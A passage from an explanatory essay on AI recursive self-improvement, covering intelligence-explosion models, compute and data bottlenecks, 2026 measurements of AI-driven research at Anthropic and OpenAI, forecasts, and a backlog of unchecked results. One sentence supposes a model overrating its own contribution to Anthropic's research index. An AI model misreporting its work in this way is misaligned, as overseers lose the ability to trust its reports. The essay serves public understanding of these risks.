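Good imagined each machine designing a more intelligent one, whereas L = C·A describes a growing number of machines. More efficient software allows more copies to run, and no copy has to be smarter than the last. Ord therefore calls the process a "labour explosion" and says that nobody has yet properly modelled an intelligence explosion.

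Chan and colleagues also consider software gains that make AI systems more capable. To fit these into the equation, they count a more capable system as a proportionally larger number of researchers, an assumption they call potentially questionable. One reason to doubt it is that, as Ho and Whitfill remark, infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably make little difference to the world. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Tadepalli points out that the equation also implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

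Ord treats the labour explosion as roughly a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making themselves smarter and would presumably choose the better mix. That is reasonable if the copies can already do every part of the research. Otherwise, adding more copies may achieve little, and the bound fails.

It is also unclear whether measuring intelligence would raise r. Gains in intelligence could be very valuable, because one brilliant researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones. But Ho and Whitfill think intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency, and slower output growth would lower r.

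This limits what the equation can show about wisdom. A workforce can grow a thousandfold without any member becoming a better judge of which aims are worth pursuing. Cunningham and colleagues make a similar point about capability. They distinguish the narrow skills that improve AI software from the broad skills that matter elsewhere, and only the narrow skills appear in their condition for self-sustaining acceleration.

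### Tadepalli's two conditions

Tadepalli's model drops the assumption that AI can do all the research. It divides AI research into many tasks and lets AI improve in both capability and efficiency. Capability, which has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere, is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is AI's output per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do. The tasks complement one another, so even great progress on one can't fully make up for neglecting another.

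Suppose AI can do half of a company's research tasks. Even if it did them at unlimited speed, the company would still have to wait for humans to do the rest. With the value Tadepalli uses for how easily tasks can replace one another, the company's research capacity could never exceed about six times that of its human staff alone. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the ceiling would rise to about 370 times. Greater efficiency therefore can't push research capacity past the ceiling, which rises only when AI becomes capable of more tasks.

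Capability alone fails for a different reason. Each newly automated task only spreads the same computing power more thinly. If the company's computing power does the work of 2,000 researchers, the company's total capacity can't exceed that of 3,000, however many tasks AI learns to do.

An explosion in this model needs both kinds of progress to be fast enough:

- The efficiency return, λ·η/β, must be above 1. Here η is the percentage by which output per unit of computing power rises when A rises by 1%.
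- The capability return, λ·μ/((1−σ)·β), must also be above 1. Here μ is the percentage by which the share of human-only tasks shrinks when A rises by 1%, and σ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily one task replaces another.

The lower of the two returns replaces r in the formula p = 1 + β·(r − 1), at least in the long run. An explosion requires the share of human-only tasks to shrink fast enough, but it doesn't require full automation, since that share never reaches zero in the model.

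Tadepalli estimated both returns from recent trends. Efficiency has grown at a continuous rate of about 0.92 a year, an estimate based mainly on how much less computation models need over time to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. Research labour has grown at about 0.86 a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an efficiency return of 1.07, barely above the threshold.

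For capability, Tadepalli used data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, on the length of tasks that AI can complete half the time. That length had doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software. If research tasks vary in length as METR's test tasks do, each doubling automates about 60% of the work that previously only humans could do. This gives a capability return of 3.45.

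Both estimates are very uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from ranges that cover the published evidence. The efficiency return was above 1 in 56% of them and the capability return in 85%, but both were above 1 in only 49%. Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the chosen ranges. The more robust finding is that the efficiency return was the weaker of the two in 80% of the draws. Better data on how fast AI is becoming cheaper to run would remove about 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together.

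The model addresses part of the complaint about first-year students, because adding copies doesn't help with a task that none of them can do. Within a single task, however, Tadepalli still treats better work as equivalent to more efficient work. An AI system with far better judgment than any human about which research to pursue would count only as more efficient at that one task. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, and including it could lower the returns considerably.

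An efficiency return of 1.07, even if correct, would not produce anything like FOOM. With β at 1 and efficiency initially growing at 0.92 a year, growth in the simple equation takes about 14 years to speed up tenfold. Tadepalli's 95% interval for this return runs from 0.45 to 2.52. The tenfold speed-up takes about eight months at the top of that interval, while growth slows down at the bottom.

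## What could slow or stop the loop

The equation dA/dt = k·A^p treats improvement as continuous, but in an AI company it happens in steps. Researchers have to finish a better training method, train a model with it and deploy that model before it can help with the next one. In August 2026, Ord showed that this delay makes it much harder for growth to reach infinity.

He writes T_n for the generation time of the nth trip around the loop and ΔA_n for the gain it brings. If every trip takes at least a day, only finitely many fit into a century. Each adds a finite amount, so A stays finite however large the gains become. According to Ord's theorem, A reaches infinity at a finite date exactly when two conditions hold:

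- Generation times shrink towards zero so fast that infinitely many trips fit into a finite time. In symbols, T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … has a finite sum. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher known for paradoxes about infinitely many steps.
- The gains add up to more than any limit, so ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without bound. This is the boundlessness condition.

The Zeno condition requires the times for all the trips around the loop to add up to a finite total. Trips of 1 year, 1/4 of a year, 1/9, 1/16 and so on meet it, because together they take about 20 months. If the trips instead take 1 year, 1/2 of a year, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the condition fails because the total grows without limit, even though each trip is shorter than the last.

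A loop must meet both conditions to have a singularity, however easily it meets one of them. Ord compares a loop whose nth trip takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A with a loop whose nth trip takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n. Only the second has a singularity. But if both start with A at 1, the first loop raises A to a number with 620 digits after four trips, which take a little over two years. After four trips, the second has raised A to only about 3 and is still roughly a century from its singularity. Whether a model has a singularity is therefore a poor guide to how much time people would have.

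### A floor under the generation time

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop in which AI researchers keep doubling the speed of the computers they run on. This loop meets both conditions. The first doubling takes two years, as it did for human engineers, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the whole series 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … adds up to four years.

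Now suppose nobody can design and build a new generation of chips in less than three months. The first four doublings still take 3.75 years and make computers 16 times as fast. Every later doubling takes three months, so speed grows sixteenfold a year. At four years, when Solomonoff's version reaches infinity, computers are 32 times as fast as at the start, and at six years they are 8,192 times as fast.

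This is ordinary exponential growth, but at eight times the pace human engineers managed. A government with a four-year term would face 32 years of progress at the old rate. Ord similarly warns that a steady tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress at the human-only rate every year, even without a singularity.

He thinks there is very likely a minimum time that each round of improvement takes. Developing a successor to today's chip-printing machines takes decades, and improving the main training process takes months. An agent can rewrite the software tools around it within seconds, but the underlying model stays the same, so those gains probably run out quickly.

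Training runs set one such floor today. Chan and colleagues note that they can take three months or more, whereas the ninth doubling of software efficiency in their tenfold speed-up scenario takes about 16 days. They mention that companies can get around this by continuing to improve a model after its main training run, or by using efficiency gains to shorten the run. If training became 256 times as efficient, a 90-day run could be cut to under nine hours and produce an equally capable model. But a company that used the whole gain to shorten the run would have none left to make the model more capable. Shorter runs would therefore help an explosion in the number of AI workers more than an explosion in their intelligence. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence of how far either method can go.

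### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. If a thousand times as many researchers had to share the same chips, most of them might spend their time waiting. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) counts this bottleneck among the strongest objections to an explosion driven by software alone.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how well extra thinking can replace extra computing power, which economists call the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce chips by choosing and designing their experiments better. If σ is below 1, research effort levels off no matter how many researchers join. A software intelligence explosion could then happen only if progress would accelerate even with a fixed number of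 human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

They inferred σ from how companies divided their spending. Between 2014 and 2024, computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries. The more strongly companies shifted towards computing power in response, the higher σ should be. The data consist of only 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek.

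The simpler version of the model gave a σ of 2.58. At that value, if labour and chips start with equal weight, a thousandfold increase in researchers raises research effort about 330-fold without any more chips.

Their other version assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, so the number of near-full-size experiments matters. Its estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments rises too. More efficient algorithms would not raise that number, because they reduce the compute needed for an experiment of a given size and increase the size of the largest models by the same factor.

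So the same 27 observations either allow an explosion or make it very unlikely, depending on one assumption about experiments. Neither estimate is secure. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. This assumption holds the number of near-full-size experiments constant, and they warn that the −0.10 could therefore be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, which implies a very different ratio. A wrong ratio would distort σ only if the true ratio had changed over the decade. The 2.58 also fell to 0.89, just below the threshold, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power differently.

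How much the need for experiments limits the loop depends largely on whether small experiments predict what works in large models. If tests at a thousandth of full size are reliable, a company can run a thousand of them for the price of one full-size test. A fixed advantage of this kind leaves Whitfill and Wu's conditions unchanged, but AI systems that kept getting better at drawing lessons from small tests could keep loosening the limit.

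### Data and work without a clear test

Language models learned most of what they know from text on the internet. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of such text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to write useful training examples for systems that outperform them.

AI can produce its own training data when its results can be checked. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that a model can write many mathematics problems and keep the ones whose answers check out. It can also practise in simulated environments that reward success, much as AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself.

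AI research suits this method fairly well, because an agent can change some training code and see whether the model learns faster. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where such checks take few resources, for example in making a finished model run faster, and less with new model designs, which take many more resources to test. Feedback can be even slower outside AI research. A biologist may wait months for an experiment, and no experiment shows whether an aim is worth pursuing. Ord doubts that even unlimited computing power would make current methods succeed where nobody has a clear way to rate the answers.

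Optimists reply that automated researchers would soon invent a way of learning that needs as few examples as people do. They would have a fairly clear test for new methods, because researchers can measure how much a model learns from a fixed amount of data. This makes the reply less circular than it seems, though it appears to rely on the explosion to remove an obstacle to the explosion. It is harder to say whether a method that does well on such tests would also learn good judgment.

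### Tasks that resist automation

In Tadepalli's model, research tasks that only humans can do may cap a company's progress. Cunningham and colleagues describe a related problem in the software itself. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing power at all, training would be only twice as efficient. Other improvements run out because they start near a natural limit. If chip software already runs at half the maximum possible speed, its speed can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress is fast on the easy parts and then stalls.

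AI might learn to do the remaining tasks before they stall progress. Chan and colleagues cite a model in which automating both software and hardware research fast enough leads to an explosion despite such bottlenecks. But they know of no data on which tasks will stay difficult or how much those tasks would slow the rest.

The loop could be slowed by a lack of research taste, the ability to tell which ideas deserve an expensive test. According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems already predict this better than human experts in some settings. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which AI has recently done well, since both reward persistence and the ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields. *Lossy self-improvement* instead predicts that more agents will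 bring more repetition and friction, and that progress will look closer to a straight line in hindsight. METR (2026) lists many ways an acceleration could fizzle out but still can't rule out a substantial one.

### Ceilings and harmless infinities

AI may also run out of room to improve. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and some chaotic systems would remain unpredictable. Ord thinks progress could stop well before AI reaches those limits. Silicon chips may fall far short of what physics allows, neural networks may not be the best design, and training data leave out much that people know but never write down. The first AI system might also have some flaw that keeps its successors from getting very far. So two explosions could end at different levels, and neither would necessarily produce an all-knowing machine.

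A limit on AI capability would protect people only if it were low. AI passed the best human chess players long ago, so human ability is not the limit in at least some fields where results can be checked.

Ord combines the floor on generation time with a ceiling on ability and gets four phases, assuming that each trip around the loop multiplies ability by a constant factor:

0. People do the research, and AI improves exponentially at a human pace.
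1. AI takes over more and more of the work. The generation time falls, so the growth rate climbs.
2. The generation time reaches its floor. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
3. AI approaches the ceiling, and the curve flattens.

An equation with a singularity could describe phase 1 well and fail as soon as phase 2 begins. By then AI might already have changed more in a year than it used to in a decade.

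Some measures, however, can reach infinity without anything dramatic happening. Suppose an AI system fails at one task in a hundred, a later version fails at one in ten thousand, and the version after that never fails. The average number of tasks between failures rises from 100 to 10,000 to infinity, while the success rate only rises from 99% to 100%. Ord thinks METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete behaves similarly. An infinite score would mean the system was perfectly reliable at tasks like those in the test, but it might still lack creativity or be unable to learn from experience.

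### Naam's case against an explosion

Ramez Naam, the software engineer who used Intel's chips as an example of a slow loop, made a longer sceptical case in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* in September 2026. He accepts that AI already helps to improve itself and expects it to keep advancing very quickly. But he thinks even a fully automated loop would probably not run away without a major conceptual breakthrough.

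He cites OpenAI's internal records, in which models working without human help reached an 80% success rate only on research tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes. On METR's coding tests, one leading model had reached the same rate on tasks that would take a person three hours. In a follow-up essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he adds that OpenAI's token use per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. A shortage of chips for experiments would produce this pattern. The pattern is weaker evidence of slow progress, since researchers can learn more from one well-chosen experiment than from several careless ones.

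In the follow-up essay, Naam also questions the value of huge numbers of AI researchers. In the tests he reviews, agents' ability to solve harder problems grew with the logarithm of the number of agents, or more slowly. If research output followed that pattern, going from a thousand agents to a million would double it, and doubling it again would take a trillion. Chan and colleagues assume instead that each doubling of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. But Naam agrees that large groups of agents can solve many separate problems faster. His argument is therefore strong if AI progress depends on a few very hard ideas, and much weaker if it comes mostly from thousands of small improvements, as Hanson thought.

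Naam's strongest point is an estimate that the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues made a similar calculation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. In past data, making software three times as efficient raised a model's score by about seven points. To sustain the loop, those seven points would have to make research about three times as productive, or roughly 15% more productive per point. Using engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point, so seven points make research not quite twice as productive.

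On these figures, Naam is right that the loop can't yet sustain itself, but it falls short by a factor of about 1.7. Engineers may overestimate how much AI helps them, in which case the true gap is wider. Cunningham and colleagues find that the benefit per point has been rising, so the loop could soon sustain itself. But according to Ord's analysis, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out without strong assumptions about the shape of the whole curve.

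Naam also saw no sign that AI progress was speeding up. But in November, after eleven weeks of work at Anthropic, METR reported that the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that outsiders could have missed this because the public models alone would fit an unchanged rate of progress with a single jump. The acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included.

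METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data to further progress over the next 12 months. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR has little confidence in that conclusion, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. The score behind the 1.9 also mainly covers tasks whose answers are easy to check. Dean Ball's *Iron Makes Iron* mentions a further objection from sceptics, that Anthropic's spending on computing power has grown even faster than its models' abilities. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but extra chips for experiments could still have helped.

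The doubled pace is consistent with Naam's main claim, because a loop too weak to sustain itself can still double the speed of progress while people keep adding chips, money and researchers.

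## How far the loop is running in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI now publish figures on how much of their AI research is done by AI. Most of these figures measure activity, such as lines of code or hours of running agents, and only a few measure progress.

### Code and research at Anthropic

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude edit and run code. Anthropic counts lines that go into production and that it can trace to Claude. Its leaders' figure of 90% or more also includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% is probably an undercount, because the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines came from automatic tools. But it is a share of lines, so a line of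 routine testing code counts as much as one that changes how a model learns.

Anthropic has also tried to measure AI's share of its research. In August, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from 1% in March, as Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The figure is based on a scale that Epoch AI developed, which Mint describes in *AI's role in building AI surging?*. At level 0, AI plays no part. At level 3, it does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it would find a problem, solve it, test the solution and put it into use without human involvement.

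By August, more than 90% of the work had reached at least level 3 and none had reached level 5, so people were still directing Claude closely for most of it.

Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company admits that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. If a model overrated its own contribution, the index would rise without any change in the research. Even an accurate 26% would only measure Claude's share of the work, and its share of the progress could be much smaller if people kept the hardest problems for themselves.

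### Agent-workdays at OpenAI

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Before June, its agents had run for fewer hours in total than its people had worked. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that 3.1 eight-hour days are 24.8 hours of running time, added up across agents that may run at once, including agents started by other agents. A researcher who keeps four agents running for six hours is close to the average. The figure counts all running time, including hours an agent spends chasing the wrong bug.

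OpenAI also announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The words "under human direction" matter because more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully, among those that would take a person four to eight hours, needed at least one human intervention. This fits the other OpenAI records Naam cited, in which models working without help reached an 80% success rate only on 15-minute tasks. An intern with a supervisor nearby can finish work that the same intern would fail at alone. OpenAI's announcement is therefore believable as a description of an assistant that works under supervision.

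OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work. Every type grew between January and August, especially technical help and monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the total. Researchers seem to ask one another for less help. Attendance fell at the sessions several teams held for colleagues with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

### Why more code is not the same as faster progress

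In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks: four to write code, three to wait for training runs, and three to decide what to try and check the results. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast, those four weeks shrink to half a week, and the whole project takes six and a half weeks, which is about 1.5 times as fast. Even if the code appeared instantly, the project would take six weeks. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has already run into it, because human code review has become a bottleneck.

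The researchers could use the time they save to run several projects at once, so the company might gain more than any single project does. But those projects would compete for the same chips. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August, and OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown a lot since 2025.

Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would have done otherwise. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes are useful, but they did not save Anthropic four years of an engineer's time, because it probably would not have assigned anyone to the job.

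Surveying staff doesn't reliably measure how much AI speeds up research. In March, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median answer was that Claude Mythos Preview, its best model at the time, let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had objected to an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and question framing, and because people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. By October, according to The Indian Express, staff using the newest internal model put the gain at about twelvefold in informal Slack polls. Infobae reports that METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

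### How much faster the models are improving

METR estimates a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) from the models' test scores, which avoids some of these problems. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, but it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports results that make the doubling look less solid. Different analyses of the same data give speed-up factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and when METR included models from all developers, the factor was only 1.4. METR suggests the difference may arise because the earlier figures for Anthropic were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to the tests than other companies do. The years before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary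 pace afterwards look like an acceleration.

Better ideas or more staff could also cause a speed-up, so METR had to estimate AI's share. It guessed about 80%, with a lot of uncertainty. If that share applies to the 1.9-fold speed-up, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times its previous rate. This is far below twelvefold, but it matters more for the loop because it concerns how fast the models improve.

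Most of this contribution came from AI used as an assistant. Anthropic's researchers told METR that fully autonomous work still contributed little, though there were signs it would soon contribute more.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic cut so much from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to verify, but argued that explaining what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. That worry is reasonable, but the cuts mean that relying on the best public evidence about the loop requires trusting a few people who saw the data.

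Anthropic has thresholds for when AI is speeding up research enough to need stronger precautions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further, writing in a comment quoted by Zvi that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already.

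### How near the loop is to sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop does not sustain itself, because each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes research about 9% more productive and the loop would need 15%. Both numbers come from short calculations and could easily change.

The 15% comes from a condition with three factors:

(return to research) × (gain in research effort per index point) × (index points per unit of software efficiency) > 1

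The first factor is r, which Cunningham and colleagues set at 1 because software efficiency and research input had each been tripling every year. The third is about 6.5, where one unit means multiplying efficiency by about 2.7. The second factor therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

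To estimate the actual gain per point, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assumed that AI barely helped engineers at the start of this period and made them four times as productive by the end, as the March poll suggested. That works out to a compounded gain of about 9% per point. If productivity only doubled, the gain was about 4% per point. To meet the threshold, research would have had to become more than nine times as productive over the whole period.

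The threshold is less certain than the gap suggests. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year when gains from every stage of building a model are included. If research input still triples, using this estimate in their condition raises r to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7%. A gain of 9% would then mean the loop is already sustaining itself. But research input may also have grown faster than they assumed. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. Counting that would lower r and raise the threshold again.

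An average since early 2025 could also hide a loop that has recently become much stronger. In the latest polls, Anthropic's staff reported about twice the gain from the newest internal model as from Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If research productivity really doubled between those two models, and the newer one scored less than about five points higher, that step would pass the 15% threshold. The polls are too weak to establish this, and human labour is only one input to research. Measuring the gain from each new model, preferably in a controlled experiment, would be more informative than another year of averages.

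### Which parts of research AI can do

Whether the gain keeps rising depends partly on how much of the research process AI can take over. AI does best when someone else has set the goal. For example, Anthropic gives every new model the code for training a small AI model and asks it to make that code run as fast as possible without breaking it. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The size of these speedups depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so a real training run would not speed up by anything close to 52 times. The results are more reliable for comparing the models with each other and with a person.

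In another project, Anthropic's agents also designed the experiments, which tested whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

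The ability to choose what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments in its researchers' sessions with Claude when the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. Mythos Preview's step was rated better 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025.

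The test includes only moments when the researcher chose badly, so it doesn't show that models choose better than researchers in general. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong move, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The improvement from 51% to 64% is still evidence that models are getting better at such choices.

Shadow evaluations led by Kapoor tested AI on something closer to a whole research project. They used two unpublished papers, so a model could not have learned the results in training. With $3,000 in credits and six days, AI produced two results, and both were rejected. Two papers are a very small sample, and leading conferences reject most submissions. But the outcome fits the pattern in Anthropic's tests, where AI is strongest when someone has already defined success.

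### Longer tasks and weaker measurements

A failure like this may not last long. METR reported on 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that the length of tasks AI can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate of about tenfold a year. That length was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who took the same tests.

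METR also has difficulty measuring the most capable models. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, a test needs enough tasks that the model fails. When METR tested Mythos Preview earlier in 2026, it could say only that this length was at least 16 hours, near the limit of what its tasks could measure. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, describes the same problem with Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimate had an interval from 5 to 66 hours. At a rate of one doubling every four months, the two ends of that interval are more than a year of progress apart.

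Longer tasks would help, but someone has to measure how long people take to complete them. Having two skilled people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of expert work, and a model released a few months later might solve most of the tasks.

The tasks that are easiest to score also differ from most real work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests with automatic scoring favour tidy problems and so exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He finds that from June to October, the length of OpenAI's own research tasks that its models could handle with 80% success grew much more slowly than METR's trend would predict. If he is right, extending METR's curve gives the wrong date for automated research, even if every point on the curve is correct.

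Epoch AI found a similar limit in its own data. The three measures on which it saw AI progress accelerate were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. However, METR reports that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score. Much of AI research is programming with fairly quick tests, so an acceleration confined to such work could still strengthen the loop. It would be weaker evidence that AI is getting better at work where success is hard to define, including most judgments about aims.

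### What researchers and forecasters expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, though technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews.

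Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often thought it would need a conceptual breakthrough. People in the companies said they had watched one objection after another turn out false. More sceptical participants pointed out that companies with investors have reasons to exaggerate. Academics face pressure too, and one participant said that a university researcher who raises the subject may look like a crackpot.

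These interviews can't show what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, found some of them through papers on self-improving AI, and asked participants to recommend others. They also held the interviews in August and September 2025, just before the acceleration that METR measured. Some of the participants' expectations have held up. Fifteen participants distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and most of them thought coming up with ideas would be harder for AI. Half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep their best research models to themselves, and METR found that the models behind Anthropic's recent acceleration were unreleased. One participant wanted to see AI complete 40-hour tasks, which he thought might take another five doublings. At METR's latest rate, models would go from 27-hour tasks to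 40-hour tasks in about two months.

Forecasters have moved their dates earlier. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before this update, the author with the earliest forecast gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The authors also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

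These numbers are judgments that depend partly on the measurements. The update's main evidence is an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one company. If that estimate is too high, the forecast is probably too early. But recent surprises have mostly been toward faster progress. According to Zvi, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI research to speed up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In an August 2025 study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective computing power, which combines chips and better software, would triple in speed by 2029. Forecasters with strong track records gave 8%.

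Partial recursive self-improvement is under way. Claude writes most of the code Anthropic uses to build the next Claude, and METR thinks this kind of help is the main reason the models are improving about twice as fast as before. But AI research is not fully automated. Nothing in Anthropic's index runs without people, and according to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model. At OpenAI, people still choose the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a system.

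## Why new knowledge can pile up faster than people can check it

A new result is of little use until somebody has checked it, understood it and acted on it. Checking a proof means confirming that every step follows, while understanding it means seeing why it holds and what else it might imply. Acting on a result might mean approving a drug, repairing a program or dropping a plan. AI speeds up some of this work far more than the rest, so results pile up waiting for the slowest part.

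### A queue that moves

Imagine a field that produces 100 results a year and has enough experts to check all of them. AI then doubles the field's output every year, while the experts' capacity to check results grows by 20% a year, which would be fast for a profession that has to train its members.

| Years since the start | New results that year | Results people can check that year | Share of new results | Backlog |
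|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% | 0 |
| 1 | 200 | 120 | 60% | 80 |
| 2 | 400 | 144 | 36% | 336 |
| 3 | 800 | 173 | 22% | 963 |

After three years, the experts check 73% more results than they used to, but they cover only about 22% of the new ones. If production stopped then and their capacity kept growing, they would still need more than three and a half years to clear the backlog.

The backlog of unchecked results may matter less because most results in any field are unimportant, and experts could concentrate on the rest. But they would have to guess which results are important before knowing whether they are true, and sorting them also takes time.

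Suppose machines take over the checking and keep up with production, so the backlog of unchecked results disappears. If people can only understand as many results as they used to check, then in the third year machines certify 800 results and people understand 173 of them, so the backlog moves from checking to understanding. If AI also explained the results well enough, the backlog would move to the engineers and regulators who have to act on them, and institutions are often slow.

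Automating part of the checking helps for a while. If machines can check 45% of the results, they handle 360 of the 800, people check another 173, and together they cover two-thirds of the year's output. After six years that share is down to about 50%, and it keeps falling towards the 45% that machines can check.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

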